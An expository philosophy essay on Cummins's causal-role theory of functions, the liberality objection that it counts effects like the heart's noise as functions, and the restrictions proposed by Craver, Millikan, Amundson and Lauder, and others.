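# The liberality objection to Cummins's account of functions, and the restrictions proposed to meet it

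## What does Cummins say a function is?

In the philosophy of science, an account of functions is a theory of what makes a statement such as "the function of the heart is to pump blood" true, and of what such a statement explains. Biologists, psychologists, engineers and sociologists make these statements all the time. The statements are puzzling because a heart does many things besides pumping, such as making a noise and taking up room in the chest, and only some of these effects seem to be what the heart is for. Aristotle held that purposes belong to nature itself. That idea lost favor after the scientific revolution and again after Darwin, but scientists kept using the language of purpose, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* recounts.

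In 1975 the philosopher Robert Cummins proposed that a part's function is whatever it contributes to a capacity of the system containing it, provided that an explanation of the capacity cites that contribution. Philosophers call this a causal-role function, and Weber (2026) writes in *Causal Role Theories* that philosophers of biology today invariably associate the idea with Cummins. Critics raise the liberality objection, which is that his account counts far too many effects as functions, including the heart's noise. Several philosophers have proposed restrictions on the account to meet this objection. The issue matters for any science that explains a whole by analyzing its parts, whether the whole is an animal or a trained neural network.

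### The two assumptions

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, begins by identifying two assumptions in nearly all earlier work. The first is that scientists name a part's function in order to explain why the part is there. The second is that a part performs its function by having effects on a containing system that help the system carry out some activity or stay in some condition. On these assumptions, to say that the heart's function is to circulate the blood is to explain why vertebrates have hearts. Cummins objects that philosophers rarely defended either assumption.

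Cummins's main targets are Carl Hempel and Ernest Nagel, who wrote the standard treatments around 1960. Hempel studied a part by its role in keeping a system "in proper working order", and Nagel by its support for the system's "characteristic activities" (both quoted in McLaughlin 2000, *Basic Positions in Philosophy of Science*). Both also thought that to explain a fact is to deduce it from premises that include general laws. On this view, explaining the heart's presence requires deducing it from such premises.

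Hempel himself saw that the deduction fails. In the case of the heart, the premises are that a certain vertebrate is in working order, that it can be in working order only if its blood circulates, and that if it had a heart, its blood would circulate. The conclusion that it has a heart does not follow, because something else might be moving the blood. Nagel in effect repaired the logic by reading function statements as statements of necessary conditions, which changes the third premise to "its blood would circulate only if it had a heart". But that premise is false, because surgeons have kept blood circulating in living vertebrates with artificial pumps.

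A defender of Nagel can limit the account to normal circumstances, since a vertebrate that has not had surgery does need a heart for circulation. Cummins replies that the function of his left kidney is to clear waste from his blood, yet in normal circumstances he could do without it because the right kidney would be enough. Saying that only the pair has a function does not help, because it implies that if anatomists had known only about the left kidney, everything they said about its function would have been false.

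Cummins finds a deeper mistake behind the faulty deductions. Even a valid deduction of the heart from the circulation would not explain why the heart is there, just as working out a building's height from the length of its shadow does not explain why the building is that high. He argues that what a part does is causally irrelevant to its being there. Artifacts are only an apparent exception. We can say that a sundial's pointer is there because its shadow tells the time, but only because somebody put it there for that reason. If the pointer turned out to be a stone fragment that fell into place when a building collapsed, and local people had merely used it to tell the time ever since, it would still have its function, but the function would not explain why it was there.

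Cummins also denies that natural selection explains the presence of hearts by what they do, as a designer's intentions explain the presence of sundials. His example is the contractile vacuole, a small chamber with which freshwater protozoans (single-celled organisms) expel the excess water that seeps into them. Some marine protozoans also have one, although they tend to lose water rather than take it in. He says the vacuole's presence almost certainly has the same explanation in both groups, so the explanation cannot depend on what the vacuole does. In his view, an organism has the parts that its inherited genetic plan specifies, mutation alters plans regardless of usefulness, and selection only weeds out the bad plans.

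The main rival to Cummins's account, unlike his, defines functions by selection. A selected-effect function is the effect for which past natural selection, or a comparable selection process, favoured a trait. Larry Wright proposed a forerunner of this view in 1973, when he defined a thing's function as the effect because of which the thing is there. Cummins objected that this "because" needed analysis as badly as "function" did, and later writers supplied the analysis from evolutionary history. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) holds that an item has a proper function, roughly, when it is a copy of earlier items that did a certain thing and it exists because they did it. This definition covers words, customs and learned behaviour as well as organs. Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991; online 2022) defines a trait's proper function as the effect for which natural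 selection selected it. On this view, a trait's function explains why the trait is present. Justin Garson, another defender, points out that biologists often use functions this way. When they say that a zebra's stripes have the function of deterring biting flies, they mean to explain why zebras have stripes. Cummins's argument does not fully answer this point, because it concerns why a given organism has the part. He grants that selection can explain why organisms of that sort exist at all, which may be all that the zebra biologist wants to explain.

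Cummins objects to the other assumption, that functions are effects serving some activity or condition of the containing system, for a different reason. It does not specify which activities and conditions count. Hempel's answer, "proper working order", is circular, because a thing is in working order when it can perform its functions, and "function" is the word being explained. Explicitly defining a part's function as its contribution to a function of the whole does not solve the problem. The vacuole would then have a function only if the protozoan had one, and the protozoan would need a still larger system with a function of its own. This series would either continue without end or stop at a function that nobody has analysed.

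Defining the privileged condition as life and health gives the wrong result in some cases. In some species of salmon, the sex organs have a function even though their working kills the animal. Adrenalin speeds up metabolism and so helps overweight people lose harmful fat, but that is not its function. Contribution to the survival of the species does better on such cases, and Cummins admits that it captures much of what evolutionary biologists say. He objects that it lists the effects biologists single out without explaining why anyone should call them functions.

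### Explaining by law and explaining by analysis

Cummins argues that pointing to what a part does explains the behaviour of the system that contains it, rather than why the part is there. He keeps the older accounts' reference to a containing system, but does not look for one privileged activity or condition that all functions must serve. Instead, he characterises functions by a style of explanation.

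Cummins's account is about explaining dispositions. Sugar is soluble, for example, which means that it would dissolve if someone put it in water. Not everything would, so sugar must dissolve because of some fact about it, and an explanation has to show how the dissolving comes about. Cummins distinguishes two ways of explaining a disposition.

One way to explain a disposition is to bring it under a general law. For example, some objects tend to rise when released under water. Each has a mass *m* and a watertight volume *V* such that *m*/*V* is less than the density of water, ρ. By Archimedes' principle, the water pushes the object up with a force equal to the weight of the water it displaces, ρ*Vg*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The object weighs *mg*, so when it is released, a net upward force of (ρ*V* − *m*)*g* makes it rise. These laws apply to stones as well as corks.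 The explanation doesn't require dividing a cork into components with different jobs, and it gives no reason to talk about functions.

The other way is to analyse the disposition, which is more naturally called a capacity here. The analyst breaks a complex capacity down into simpler ones, belonging to the system or its parts, and shows that exercising them in an organised way amounts to exercising the complex one. Cummins calls this organisation a program, meaning only that one could write it as a flow chart.

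Cummins's plainest example is an assembly line that produces something such as a radio. No worker or machine on the line needs to be able to make a radio. Each station has one task, and the stations produce a radio by carrying out their tasks in the right order. To explain how the line can do this, one cites what each worker or machine can do and how the work passes between them. Suppose one worker can solder, whistle and speak Portuguese. Soldering is that worker's function on the line because it is the ability used to explain the line's output. If the line also makes a second product, a skill not used to make radios may be the worker's function with respect to that product.

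This kind of explanation is called functional analysis. The capacity being explained is the target capacity, and the simpler capacities of the parts are component capacities. Circuit diagrams work the same way, since each symbol stands for any physical object with a certain capacity and the lines show how the objects are organised. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives colour vision as an example from psychology. Three kinds of cone cell in the eye respond differently to different wavelengths, the retina combines their responses, and a signal goes to the visual cortex. One can then analyse a cone cell's capacity to respond into the behaviour of its light-sensitive molecules.

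Cummins hopes that repeated analysis will end in component capacities simple enough to fall under general laws, so explanation by analysis is compatible with explanation by law. A flow chart alone is not enough. In later work he also required showing that real structures in the system have the capacities the analysis assigns to them.

### The definition

Functions enter with the analysis. Cummins states the connection in a definition, numbered (9) in his paper, that has five variables. Let *A* be an analytical account of the capacity of a system *s* to ψ. Then, relative to *A*, the function of *x* in *s* is to φ if and only if

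1. *x* can φ in *s*, and
2. *A* explains the capacity of *s* to ψ appropriately and adequately, and does so partly by citing the capacity of *x* to φ in *s*.

The Greek letters stand for verbs. For the heart, the variables take these values:

| Variable | What it stands for | The case of the heart |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | the containing system | the circulatory system |
| ψ | what *s* can do, the target capacity | transport oxygen around the body |
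| *x* | the part | the heart |
| φ | what *x* can do in *s*, the component capacity | pump |
| *A* | the analysis of the target capacity | the account of how circulation delivers oxygen |

Suppose a physiologist wants to know how the circulatory system transports oxygen. A simple version of *A* is that blood takes up oxygen in the lungs, the heart pumps the blood through the vessels, the arteries carry it to the tissues, oxygen leaves through the thin walls of the capillaries, and the veins bring the blood back. The heart can pump in a circulatory system, so condition 1 holds. Condition 2 also holds, because the account is good and without the pumping it would not explain why the blood moves. Relative to this account, then, the function of the heart is to pump.

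In this analysis, transporting oxygen is the capacity that the heart's pumping helps to explain, not the heart's function. If we instead analyse the whole animal's ability to keep running, the animal is *s*, the circulatory system is *x*, and transporting oxygen is the φ that the account cites. The animal itself has a function only if someone analyses a larger system that contains it, such as a hive or an ecosystem. The definition avoids the regress that troubled the older view because it requires the containing system to have a capacity, but not a function.

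Cummins's account also handles the cases that defeated Hempel and Nagel. An artificial pump in a patient's chest has the function of pumping for the same reason as the heart it replaced. Each of two kidneys has the function of clearing waste, since an account of how the body clears waste can cite them both. Cummins is not trying to deduce that a heart or a left kidney must be present, so it doesn't matter that something else could have done the same work.

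Cummins needs a slightly different form for the activities of a whole system. When a person who knows nothing about cooking bakes a cake by following a recipe, we ask about the function of the stirring, not of the cook. The stirring may have the function of keeping the mixture from sticking to the pot at one step and a different function at another, so here too the function is relative to an account.

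The phrase "relative to *A*" is the most unusual part of the definition. In ordinary speech, people say that the heart has a function without mentioning an analysis. Cummins says this is because everyone assumes the same analysis, the one in terms of transport. Weber counts this relativity as one of two radical departures from earlier thinking, the other being the refusal to explain why the part is there. A part has a function relative to the capacity an investigator wants to explain, so an investigator with a different question may assign it a different function. The word "appropriately" in condition 2 sets some limit on this, since Cummins adds three conditions on when an analysis is worth giving, but he treats them as matters of degree.

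By condition 1, if a heart is too diseased to pump, pumping is not its function in that body. Millikan objects that pumping clearly is still its function, just as a broken can opener is still for opening cans. We can say that something has malfunctioned because a thing can fail to fulfil its purpose. She concludes that Cummins has defined what it is for a thing to function *as* a pump, which differs from having pumping as its purpose. A rock can function as a paperweight without being for anything. Cummins would accept much of this. He explicitly sets aside the intentions of designers and users, while granting that, relative to those intentions, a device can have the function of preventing accidents even if it cannot prevent them. Brains and societies have no designers whose intentions a scientist could consult. This reply handles the can opener better than the heart, however, because Millikan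 appeals to the heart's ancestors, not to a designer, to say what it is for.

### Neither benefit nor selection

The definition does not require that ψ be good for the system, or that evolution have favoured *x* for its φ-ing. Cummins defends the omission of benefit with an example about pigeons. Flying might stop helping pigeons to maintain their species, or even make it harder, if they had no serious predators, plenty of food close by and no reason to migrate, so that flight only wasted energy. Biologists would still say that a function of the wings is to enable pigeons to fly. The birds would still be flying, and explaining how would require the same analysis of the skeleton and wings. That analysis would lose its point only if the wings stopped working as wings, as in penguins and ostriches.

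Cummins contrasts this with freshwater protozoans successfully moved to the sea. We probably would say that their vacuole had lost its function, because the organism would no longer be expelling excess water, so there would be no exercise of that capacity to explain. In Cummins's view, the two cases differ in whether the capacity is still in use, which is a separate matter from whether its use benefits the organism.

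The pigeon example is a strong objection to tying functions to present benefit. It is a weaker objection to selected-effect accounts, because Millikan or Neander can agree that the function of the wings is flight, since past selection favoured them for it, whatever flight does for pigeons now. The example does show that an anatomist can complete the analysis without consulting that history.

Millikan herself describes a case that does separate the two accounts. Suppose stray molecules came together by accident to form an exact double of a living person. The thing in its chest would move blood through its body, but it would have no proper function, because it was not copied from anything and has no history of selection. Millikan accepts this result and compares the double's organs to fool's gold. By Cummins's definition, the thing in the double's chest has the function of pumping once somebody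 explains the double's circulation by citing what it does. Millikan replies that no such double has ever existed, and that in the actual world anything with an interesting causal-role function has a corresponding proper function.

That reply depends heavily on the word "interesting". Without conditions on benefit or selection, any capacity of any system is a candidate for ψ, and only the definition's requirement that the analysis be appropriate and adequate could exclude one.

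## What exactly is the liberality objection?

The problem of unwanted functions is older than Cummins's definition. In 1959 Hempel considered whether "the heartbeat has the function of circulating the blood" might mean only that the heartbeat circulates the blood. He rejected this reading because the heartbeat also produces heart sounds, which is not its function. An account of functions therefore has to distinguish a part's functions from its other effects. Hempel did this by appeal to the organism's proper working, which depends on circulation but not on the sounds.

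Cummins saw that the problem remains even if functions do not explain why a part is there. Suppose we use the heart to explain circulation, and not the heart's own presence. We can argue that vertebrates with a beating heart in the usual place have circulating blood, that this animal has such a heart, and that its blood therefore circulates. This argument is sound, but so is a parallel argument that the animal produces heart sounds. Explaining something about the whole animal is therefore not enough to distinguish the heart's function from its other effects.

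Hempel and Nagel could specify a system's goal in advance and count as functions only the effects that help to achieve it. Cummins dropped this restriction because he thought every version of it was circular, incomplete or wrong about particular cases. In *Function Without Purpose*, Amundson and Lauder (1994) defend his account as a description of what anatomists do, but they acknowledge that without the restriction he needs some other way to limit the list of functions. They say this need leads to the most frequent challenge to his approach, which is that critics can easily invent whimsical analyses that seem to satisfy his definition.

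### The argument

The challenge has three premises:

1. Nearly any effect of a part helps to explain some capacity of some system that contains the part.
2. On Cummins's definition, every effect that helps to explain a capacity of a containing system is a function.
3. Biology separates a part's functions from its accidental effects.

Premises 1 and 2 together imply that nearly every effect of a part is a function. Biologists do not use the word that way, so the definition is too broad. This is the liberality objection, also known as the promiscuity objection.

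Cummins gave the best argument for premise 1 when he criticised Hempel and Nagel. He wrote that whatever effect of a part one names, the containing system will have some activity or condition to which that effect contributes. For example, the beating heart keeps the circulatory system from being entirely quiet, and the appendix keeps people vulnerable to appendicitis. To produce such examples, one can ask what difference an effect makes to the whole, then describe that difference as something the whole can do. This method does not require the whole to have a goal, so it threatens Cummins's definition as much as the older ones. The word "nearly" allows for effects that make no difference to anything larger.

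Premise 2 needs more care because the definition makes functions relative to an analysis. Once someone has chosen the target capacity, the definition is fairly strict. An explanation of how blood carries oxygen to the tissues doesn't appeal to the heart's noise, so making noise is not a function relative to that explanation. Garson (2013), in *The Functional Sense of Mechanism*, accepts that on causal-role accounts in general, researchers who have settled what the whole system does can't assign functions to its parts as they like. The liberality comes from the choice of the containing system *s* and the target capacity ψ. If a part has a function whenever *some* analysis cites what it does, then being free to choose ψ also makes us freer to assign functions.

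A defender might say that this does no harm, because someone who says that the heart's function is to thump, relative to a study of bodily noises, does not contradict a physiologist who says that its function is to pump. Cummins grants that, relative to some analysis, it may be true that the heart's function is to make a throbbing sound, but he denies that a trivial analysis should be enough to support the claim. He says that his account can draw distinctions only if it is a nontrivial matter whether a capacity has an appropriate analysis. He therefore accepts that he must show that some analyses do not confer functions.

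Summaries of Cummins's view often state premise 2 with less qualification than he does. *Rethinking Biological Functions*, for example, describes a function on the causal-role account as any causal role that a trait plays within a complex system, so the heart's pressure waves count as a function along with its contractions. This omits Cummins's condition that the analysis must explain the target capacity "appropriately and adequately". Premise 2 is false if that condition excludes enough analyses, but the summary is fair if it excludes very few.

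Biologists' usage supports premise 3. Garson cites the evolutionary biologist George C. Williams, who wrote in 1966 that we should not regard a fox's paws as a mechanism for constructing paths through snow, or an earthworm's activities as a mechanism for improving soil. Garson adds that a dolphin's fin can act as a hook that entangles the animal in a net, but entanglement is not the fin's function. The objection requires only that some effects are still accidents, even if others that began as accidents have become biologically important. Exaptations and spandrels, which Millikan (2021) discusses, show how this change can happen. Exaptations are features that now serve a use for which selection did not originally favour them, while spandrels arose as by-products of other features and may later prove useful.

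### Four test cases

Critics illustrate the objection with four kinds of example: accidental effects, non-living systems, harmful capacities, and target capacities chosen at will. Premise 3, as stated above, fits only the accidental effects. The other three rely on different beliefs about what functions are, so they amount to different objections.

The standard example of an accidental effect is the heart's noise. Hempel used it against the idea that a function is simply an effect, and Cummins used it to test his own definition. He imagines an account of the "circulatory noise" of mammals, in which the sounds of the parts of the circulatory system combine into a noise that the system can produce at various volumes and tempos. The heartbeat makes the noise throb, and the heart's capacity to beat at various rates explains why the tempo can vary. Here the containing system is the circulatory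 system, the target capacity is producing the noise at different tempos, and the heart's contribution is a throbbing sound. Cummins presumes that all of this is true. The complaint is that the definition seems to give the heart's noise the same standing as its real work, though the noise is only a by-product of that work.

Cummins mentions a suggestion that heart sounds have a psychological function. If a baby grew calm on hearing its mother's heartbeat, a psychologist explaining the calming could say without oddity that the heart functioned as a noise-maker. The critics' example depends on the ordinary case, in which the noise has no such role.

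Amundson and Lauder report another example of an accidental effect, from the philosopher Elliott Sober (1993). Through its mass, the heart allows an organism to have a certain weight. A 300-gram heart adds 300 grams to the total, as would 300 grams of fat. With respect to weight, an animal is an aggregate, meaning that its weight is just the sum of its parts' weights. Amundson and Lauder group this example with examples of non-living systems because they consider all of them biologically uninteresting. But an animal is a living system and its heart does have a function, so the complaint is closer to the one about noise.

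Millikan contributed the best-known example of a non-living system. Clouds make rain, which fills streams and rivers and so helps to keep the soil moist enough for plants. If the target capacity is the water cycle's keeping soil moist, then by Cummins's definition making rain is arguably the function of clouds. Amundson and Lauder attribute a similar example to Neander, in which the movements of the plates that make up the earth's outer shell have a function in the tectonic system. The complaint is that nothing in the water cycle is *for* anything, so its parts should have no functions at all. It is not that a by-product has been mistaken for a function, since clouds have no other function to contrast with making rain.

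Millikan calls Cummins's notion of function highly illuminating. She agrees that clouds function as rain producers in the water cycle, but not that they have a purpose. Her cloud example therefore counts directly against his account only if the word "function", as scientists use it, always implies a purpose.

Garson argues that a causal-role account allows harmful effects to count as functions. In myasthenia gravis, an autoimmune disorder, the body's defences disrupt the acetylcholine receptors, the molecules through which a muscle receives the nerve's signal to contract, and this causes paralysis. Garson argues that if researchers took an interest in this disease, the account would entitle them to say that causing paralysis is a function of the receptors. He makes the same argument about the neural tube, the embryonic structure that becomes the brain and spinal cord. If the tube fails to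 close at the head end, the baby lacks large parts of its brain, which is called anencephaly. An embryologist can cite the tube in explaining how this happens, but producing anencephaly is not the tube's function.

Unlike heart noise, disease is something researchers have excellent reasons to analyse, and the analysis may be as intricate as any in the study of healthy bodies. The complaint here is that functions belong to the proper operation of an organism, which disease disrupts.

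Tumours also raise the question of whose harm matters. During immune therapy, some tumours become resistant by changing which proteins they produce. Garson allows that this mechanism has a function for the tumour, though not for the patient. Cummins's definition does not require anyone to say whom a function is for. An oncologist analysing the tumour's resistance could assign a function to the protein changes, and one analysing how the cancer disables the patient could assign the same changes functions within the patient's body.

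Not everyone regards these results as mistakes. Carl Craver, who holds a version of the causal-role account, accepts that there are mechanisms for heart disease and drug addiction. The disease cases refute Cummins's account only if causing a disease cannot be a function.

The complaint that the target capacity can be chosen at will has no standard example, since any capacity would do. On causal-role accounts, as Garson describes them, a part's function is its contribution to some phenomenon that a research community has taken an interest in. A physiologist who asks how muscles contract and a pathologist who asks how they become paralysed could then give the same receptors opposed functions, and Cummins's definition would provide no grounds for choosing between them. The philosopher John Searle goes further and argues that functions always depend on people's values.

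This complaint would remain even if investigators always chose sensibly. Someone who decided by tossing a coin to analyse oxygen transport would correctly conclude that the heart's function is to pump. But most people think the heart had this function before anyone chose a capacity to explain. Cummins could reply that an analysis need only be possible, even if nobody has given it. The heart's function would then not depend on anyone's interest, but the heart would also have a function relative to every other possible analysis, including the analysis of circulatory noise.

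### Why the cases need different cures

A condition that excludes one kind of example may not exclude the others. If only living systems could have parts with functions, clouds and geological plates would be excluded, but heart noise and disease would remain. The condition would also rule out functions for the parts of radios and assembly lines, which Cummins's account handles especially well.

A requirement of complex organisation works for different cases. Garson notes that it might explain why a dropped vase does not have the function of falling to the ground. It might exclude Sober's example too, since a sum of weights involves hardly any organisation. But Garson points out that it would not explain why the neural tube lacks the function of producing anencephaly. An embryo's development is highly organised even when it goes wrong.

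Requiring a function to benefit the organism would exclude most diseases. It would not so easily exclude heart sounds, because they help doctors diagnose illness and so contribute to health and survival, a point Cummins credits to the philosophers Frankfurt and Poole. The requirement also does not clearly apply to the water cycle, which has no welfare of its own, although its rain benefits plants.

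To meet the complaint about arbitrary choice, a restriction would have to specify which capacities count and give a reason that does not depend on an investigator's preference. It could also exclude the other examples, depending on which capacities it includes. If it included keeping soil moist, for instance, clouds would still have the function of making rain. A proposed restriction therefore has to pass each of the four tests separately.

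### Too many functions and too few

Critics often combine the liberality objection with the charge that Cummins's account cannot allow for malfunction, as in the case of the diseased heart. Amundson and Lauder rightly treat the malfunction charge as a separate and more complex criticism. It is that the definition denies parts functions they do have, whereas the liberality objection is that it assigns them functions they lack.

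The liberality problem arises because condition 2 of the definition leaves the choice of target capacity open, while the malfunction problem comes from condition 1, which requires that a part be able to perform its function.

Myasthenia gravis illustrates both objections. According to the liberality objection, Cummins's definition wrongly allows researchers to say that the function of the disrupted receptors is to cause paralysis. According to the objection about malfunction, the definition wrongly implies that receptors too damaged to help the muscle contract no longer have the function of doing so.

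Millikan's argument about malfunction rests on how we classify things. We use words such as "heart", "can opener" and "mating display" to group things by what they are for, and a defective member belongs to its group as fully as a working one. She distinguishes being defective from being a borderline case. A monograph, for example, may be a borderline book without being a defective one. Nor is being defective just a matter of differing from typical members that do the job, since a typical mating display may fail to attract a mate. Neander likewise argues that biology needs a normative notion of function, one that allows for failure, and that such a notion must refer to history.

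Amundson and Lauder answer that anatomists can classify organs by features other than function. Anatomists can identify a severely malformed vertebrate heart by its tissue, its connections to other parts and its origin in the embryo, even if it could never pump. This explains how a heart that cannot pump can still be a heart, but it does not show that such a heart has the function of pumping, and it has no bearing on whether making noise is also a function.

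Solving either problem can leave the other unsolved. Suppose we count only contributions to survival as functions, and that this excludes heart noise. A heart that cannot pump still fails condition 1, so pumping is still not its function. Suppose instead that we weaken condition 1, so that a part has whatever function healthy parts of its kind perform. Pumping is then the function of a diseased heart, but healthy hearts also make noise, and if noise-making still counts as a function, a heart that pumped silently would be malfunctioning.

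Selected-effect accounts give a single answer to the problems of liberality and malfunction. Past selection favoured hearts because they pumped, rather than because they made noise, and this is true even of the ancestors of a heart that cannot pump. This may be why defenders of these accounts tend to present the two criticisms together, but a restriction on Cummins's account can meet the liberality objection without explaining malfunction.

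### Which premise each reply rejects

Amundson and Lauder reject premise 1 as a claim about actual science. They argue that philosophers can invent an analysis in which almost any effect plays a part, but that working scientists do not analyse clouds or geological plates in this way because the results would be uninteresting.

Most other replies reject premise 2, the claim that every contribution to a capacity is a function. Cummins does so by denying that trivial analyses are appropriate. Craver requires the parts to form an organised mechanism, and Paul Sheldon Davies requires a system with a hierarchy of levels. Other philosophers limit the target capacities to those that scientists in a particular field have reason to explain, or to those connected with survival, self-maintenance or ancestry. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* adds a condition about causal history so that functional analysis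 picks out selected effects. Strictly speaking, anyone who adds a condition concedes that the 1975 definition was too wide and offers a replacement for which premise 2 is false.

The remaining replies concern premise 3. A philosopher who thinks that functions depend on an investigator's perspective can deny that biology draws a single line between functions and accidents. On this view, where the line falls depends on the investigator's question, and even causing a disease can be a function relative to a study of the disease. Someone who follows Millikan in recognising two notions of function can instead accept all three premises and deny that the conclusion follows. Premises 2 and 3 would not conflict, because premise 2 would be about what parts function as and premise 3 about what they are for.

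## Do Cummins's own conditions exclude the heart's noise?

Cummins anticipates the problem of heart noise and tries to deal with it in the closing pages of his paper. He invents an account of circulatory noise, numbered (10), that is meant to be obviously trivial because it explains a noise by the smaller noises that make it up. He then asks whether we can dismiss the account on principle. In a footnote he considers the possibility that no such principle exists because people apply the word "function" arbitrarily, and he writes that he cannot take this seriously.

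### The three measures

His answer is that functional analysis is more valuable in some cases than in others. He proposes that the explanatory interest of an analysis is roughly proportional to three things:

1. how much less sophisticated the component capacities are than the target capacity;
2. how much the component capacities differ in type from the target capacity;
3. how complex an organisation the analysis attributes to the system.

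The measures compare the capacities and the organisation that an analysis cites, and these stay the same whatever the reader cares about, although the word "interest" may suggest otherwise. Amundson and Lauder call the measures internal criteria, which make up for the external goal that Cummins gave up.

The measures tend to rise and fall together. If the parts can do only simple things that are quite unlike what the whole does, their organisation must be elaborate. Cummins's best example is computing, where a component that can only store a one or a zero does nothing that resembles logic, but enough of these components, suitably organised, can solve logic problems and recognise patterns. He thinks this is why analysis appeals so much to psychologists, who want to know how a brain made of comparatively unsophisticated parts can have very sophisticated capacities.

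Cummins adds that the more an explanation relies on how a system is organised, the less it matters what the system is made of. A person and a machine might therefore solve a problem in substantially the same way. He contrasts this with a bell and a synthesizer that make similar sounds, where we should not expect similar explanations. We explain the synthesizer's sound by showing how its circuits work together to generate, filter and amplify electrical signals. The bell rings because it is a piece of metal with a certain shape and stiffness, and somebody struck it. It is better to explain this with the general laws of vibration, just as we use Archimedes' principle to explain why a cork rises. Dividing the bell into segments and saying that each one vibrates would teach us very little, because a vibrating segment is so much like a vibrating bell.

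The table applies the three measures to these cases and to circulation.

| Target capacity | Are the component capacities simpler? | Are they different in type? | Is the organisation complex? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transporting oxygen | Yes. Pumping, carrying and directing the flow are each simpler than supplying a body. | Yes. None of them is itself a way of supplying tissues. | Yes. The parts must connect in the right order and act at the right times. |
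| Circulatory noise, as in (10) | Slightly. Each sound is a little simpler than the combination. | No. Sounds explain a sound. | Hardly. The sounds just combine. |
| A bell's ring | Hardly. | No. Vibrations explain a vibration. | No. |
| A synthesizer's imitation of a bell | Yes. Each circuit does one simple job. | Yes. Most of the circuits only alter electrical signals. | Yes. The sound depends on how the circuits connect. |

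Cummins places (10) at the same end of the scale as the bell. He thinks we could explain the noise by general laws without losing much, so talk of functions is "comparatively strained and pointless". He does not rate circulation, but Craver (2001), in *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, judges that it arguably does well on all three measures. Craver regards these measures as symptoms of an interesting analysis, not as an account of what makes it interesting. He also points out that Cummins never defines "less sophisticated" or "different in type", and suggests that parts may be simpler than the whole and different in type from it merely because they are parts. In that case almost any analysis would pass on simplicity and type, and only the complexity of the organisation could separate good analyses from trivial ones.

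So far the comparison favours Cummins. But he wrote (10) himself and worded it so that sounds explain a sound. The critics' example was the heart's noise, not his description of it, so we should also apply the measures to the explanation cardiologists give.

### How a heart makes its sounds

A normal heart makes two main sounds with each beat. The first comes when the valves between the upper and lower chambers (the mitral and tricuspid) close, and the second when the valves at the exits from the lower chambers (the aortic and pulmonary) close. *The CirCor DigiScope Dataset* attributes the sounds mainly to vibrations of the valves and to turbulence as blood enters the arteries. Even this brief explanation is better than (10), because opening and closing are not kinds of sound.

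Shahmohammadi, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Hemodynamics-driven mathematical model of first and second heart sound generation*, give a much fuller explanation. They say earlier researchers had already refuted the idea that the valves alone make the sounds, and they build on a theory that R. F. Rushmer proposed in 1955. When the pressure difference across an open valve reverses, blood begins to flow backwards. The backflow shuts the valve, which abruptly stops the blood and makes it vibrate, along with the valve and the walls of the surrounding chambers and arteries. *Correlation of blood pressure and the ratio of S1 to S2* also traces heart sounds to the sudden acceleration or deceleration of blood.

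In the mathematical model, the blood on each side of a valve is a mass. The valve and the walls act both as springs, which pull the blood back when it moves, and as dampers, which use up the energy of the movement. Newton's second law then gives

**M**ẍ + **C**ẋ + **K**x = **f**(*t*)

Here x stands for the displacements of the two masses of blood, ẋ for their velocities and ẍ for their accelerations. **M** contains the masses, **C** the damping and **K** the stiffness of the springs. The force **f** comes from the pressure difference across the valve while blood is flowing backwards. The same equation applies to all four valves, with different values for each. An existing computer model of the whole heart and circulation supplies the pressures and chamber volumes at each moment.

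Shahmohammadi and colleagues compared the simulation's results with measurements from five pigs and recordings from people's chests. In the simulation, the first sound came 27 milliseconds after the mitral valve closed, compared with 22 in the pigs. The second came 15 milliseconds after the aortic valve closed, compared with 27 in the pigs. The model also explains why the first sound gets louder during exercise. Pressure in the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, rises faster, which increases the force that sets the blood vibrating. In (10), Cummins mentions that the noise varies in volume but doesn't explain why. The model is one-dimensional, assumes generic anatomy and does not cover heart murmurs, but it is a serious explanation of how hearts make their normal sounds.

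This explanation does well on all three measures. Shutting, blocking a flow and springing back are simpler capacities than producing a pair of sounds that changes with exercise, and they differ in type from making a sound. The organisation is also complex, because the four valves must close in a certain order, at times that depend on the pressures in every chamber. In the simulation, the mitral valve's part of the first sound came 15 milliseconds before the tricuspid valve's.

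A defender of Cummins might answer that the last step is still much like a bell, since a sudden shock makes something elastic vibrate. That is true, and it probably puts the heart below the synthesizer on Cummins's scale. But explaining when the sounds occur, or why one of them gets louder with exercise, requires describing how the chambers and valves work together, and explaining a bell's ring requires no comparable description.

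A better defence is that nearly all the organisation cited in explaining the noise is already part of the explanation of circulation, and the part that deals with sound adds only some masses, springs and dampers. We might therefore count only the organisation specific to the capacity being analysed. Cummins doesn't suggest this, and it would exclude too much, because an explanation of speech relies on most of the apparatus of breathing, but the lungs still have a function in speech. Without some such rule, however, a by-product of a complex system will usually have a complex explanation just because the system is complex. A minimum standard of complexity is therefore a poor way to exclude by-products such as the heart's noise.

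The explanation's target capacity is making the sounds, so it assigns functions first to the heart's parts. Relative to this analysis, a function of the mitral valve is to make the blood vibrate by stopping it suddenly, and a function of the ventricle's wall is to vibrate with the blood. These functions are as unwelcome as the original example, since a biologist would say that the valve is for preventing backflow. To get a function for the whole heart, we can take the body as the containing system and ask how it produces the sounds that a microphone picks up on the chest. Shahmohammadi and colleagues also model this by adding filters for the tissue that the sound passes through. The heart produces vibrations and the chest muffles them, so relative to this analysis the heart's function is to make noise.

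This last step is no better than (10), because it again explains a sound by a sound. But Cummins expects a good analysis to continue downwards, from the capacities of organs to the capacities of their parts, and he does not say that each step must be interesting by itself. The analysis as a whole meets his conditions. Weber also draws this consequence from the account, writing that if investigators wanted to understand the sound of circulation, the heart's function would be to make thumping noises. Cummins's conditions therefore allow making noise to count as a function of the heart, though they exclude a crude description of the noise.

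### True, or only worth saying?

It is also unclear what the conditions were meant to exclude. Condition 2 of Cummins's definition requires an analysis to be appropriate as well as adequate. If an uninteresting analysis is not appropriate, the claim that the heart has the function of making noise relative to (10) is false. On another reading, the claim is true but not worth making, just as there is rarely any reason to say that the Eiffel Tower is taller than a pencil.

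Some of what Cummins writes supports the stricter reading. The word "appropriately" is part of the definition, and he introduces the three measures because he wants his account to draw distinctions. Yet the measures are measures of interest, and a "strained and pointless" remark may well be true. He also says in a footnote that the issue is only that (10) should not be enough to support the claim about noise, not whether (10) forces us to say something false. This leaves open whether (10) fails to make the statement true or only fails to make it worth asserting.

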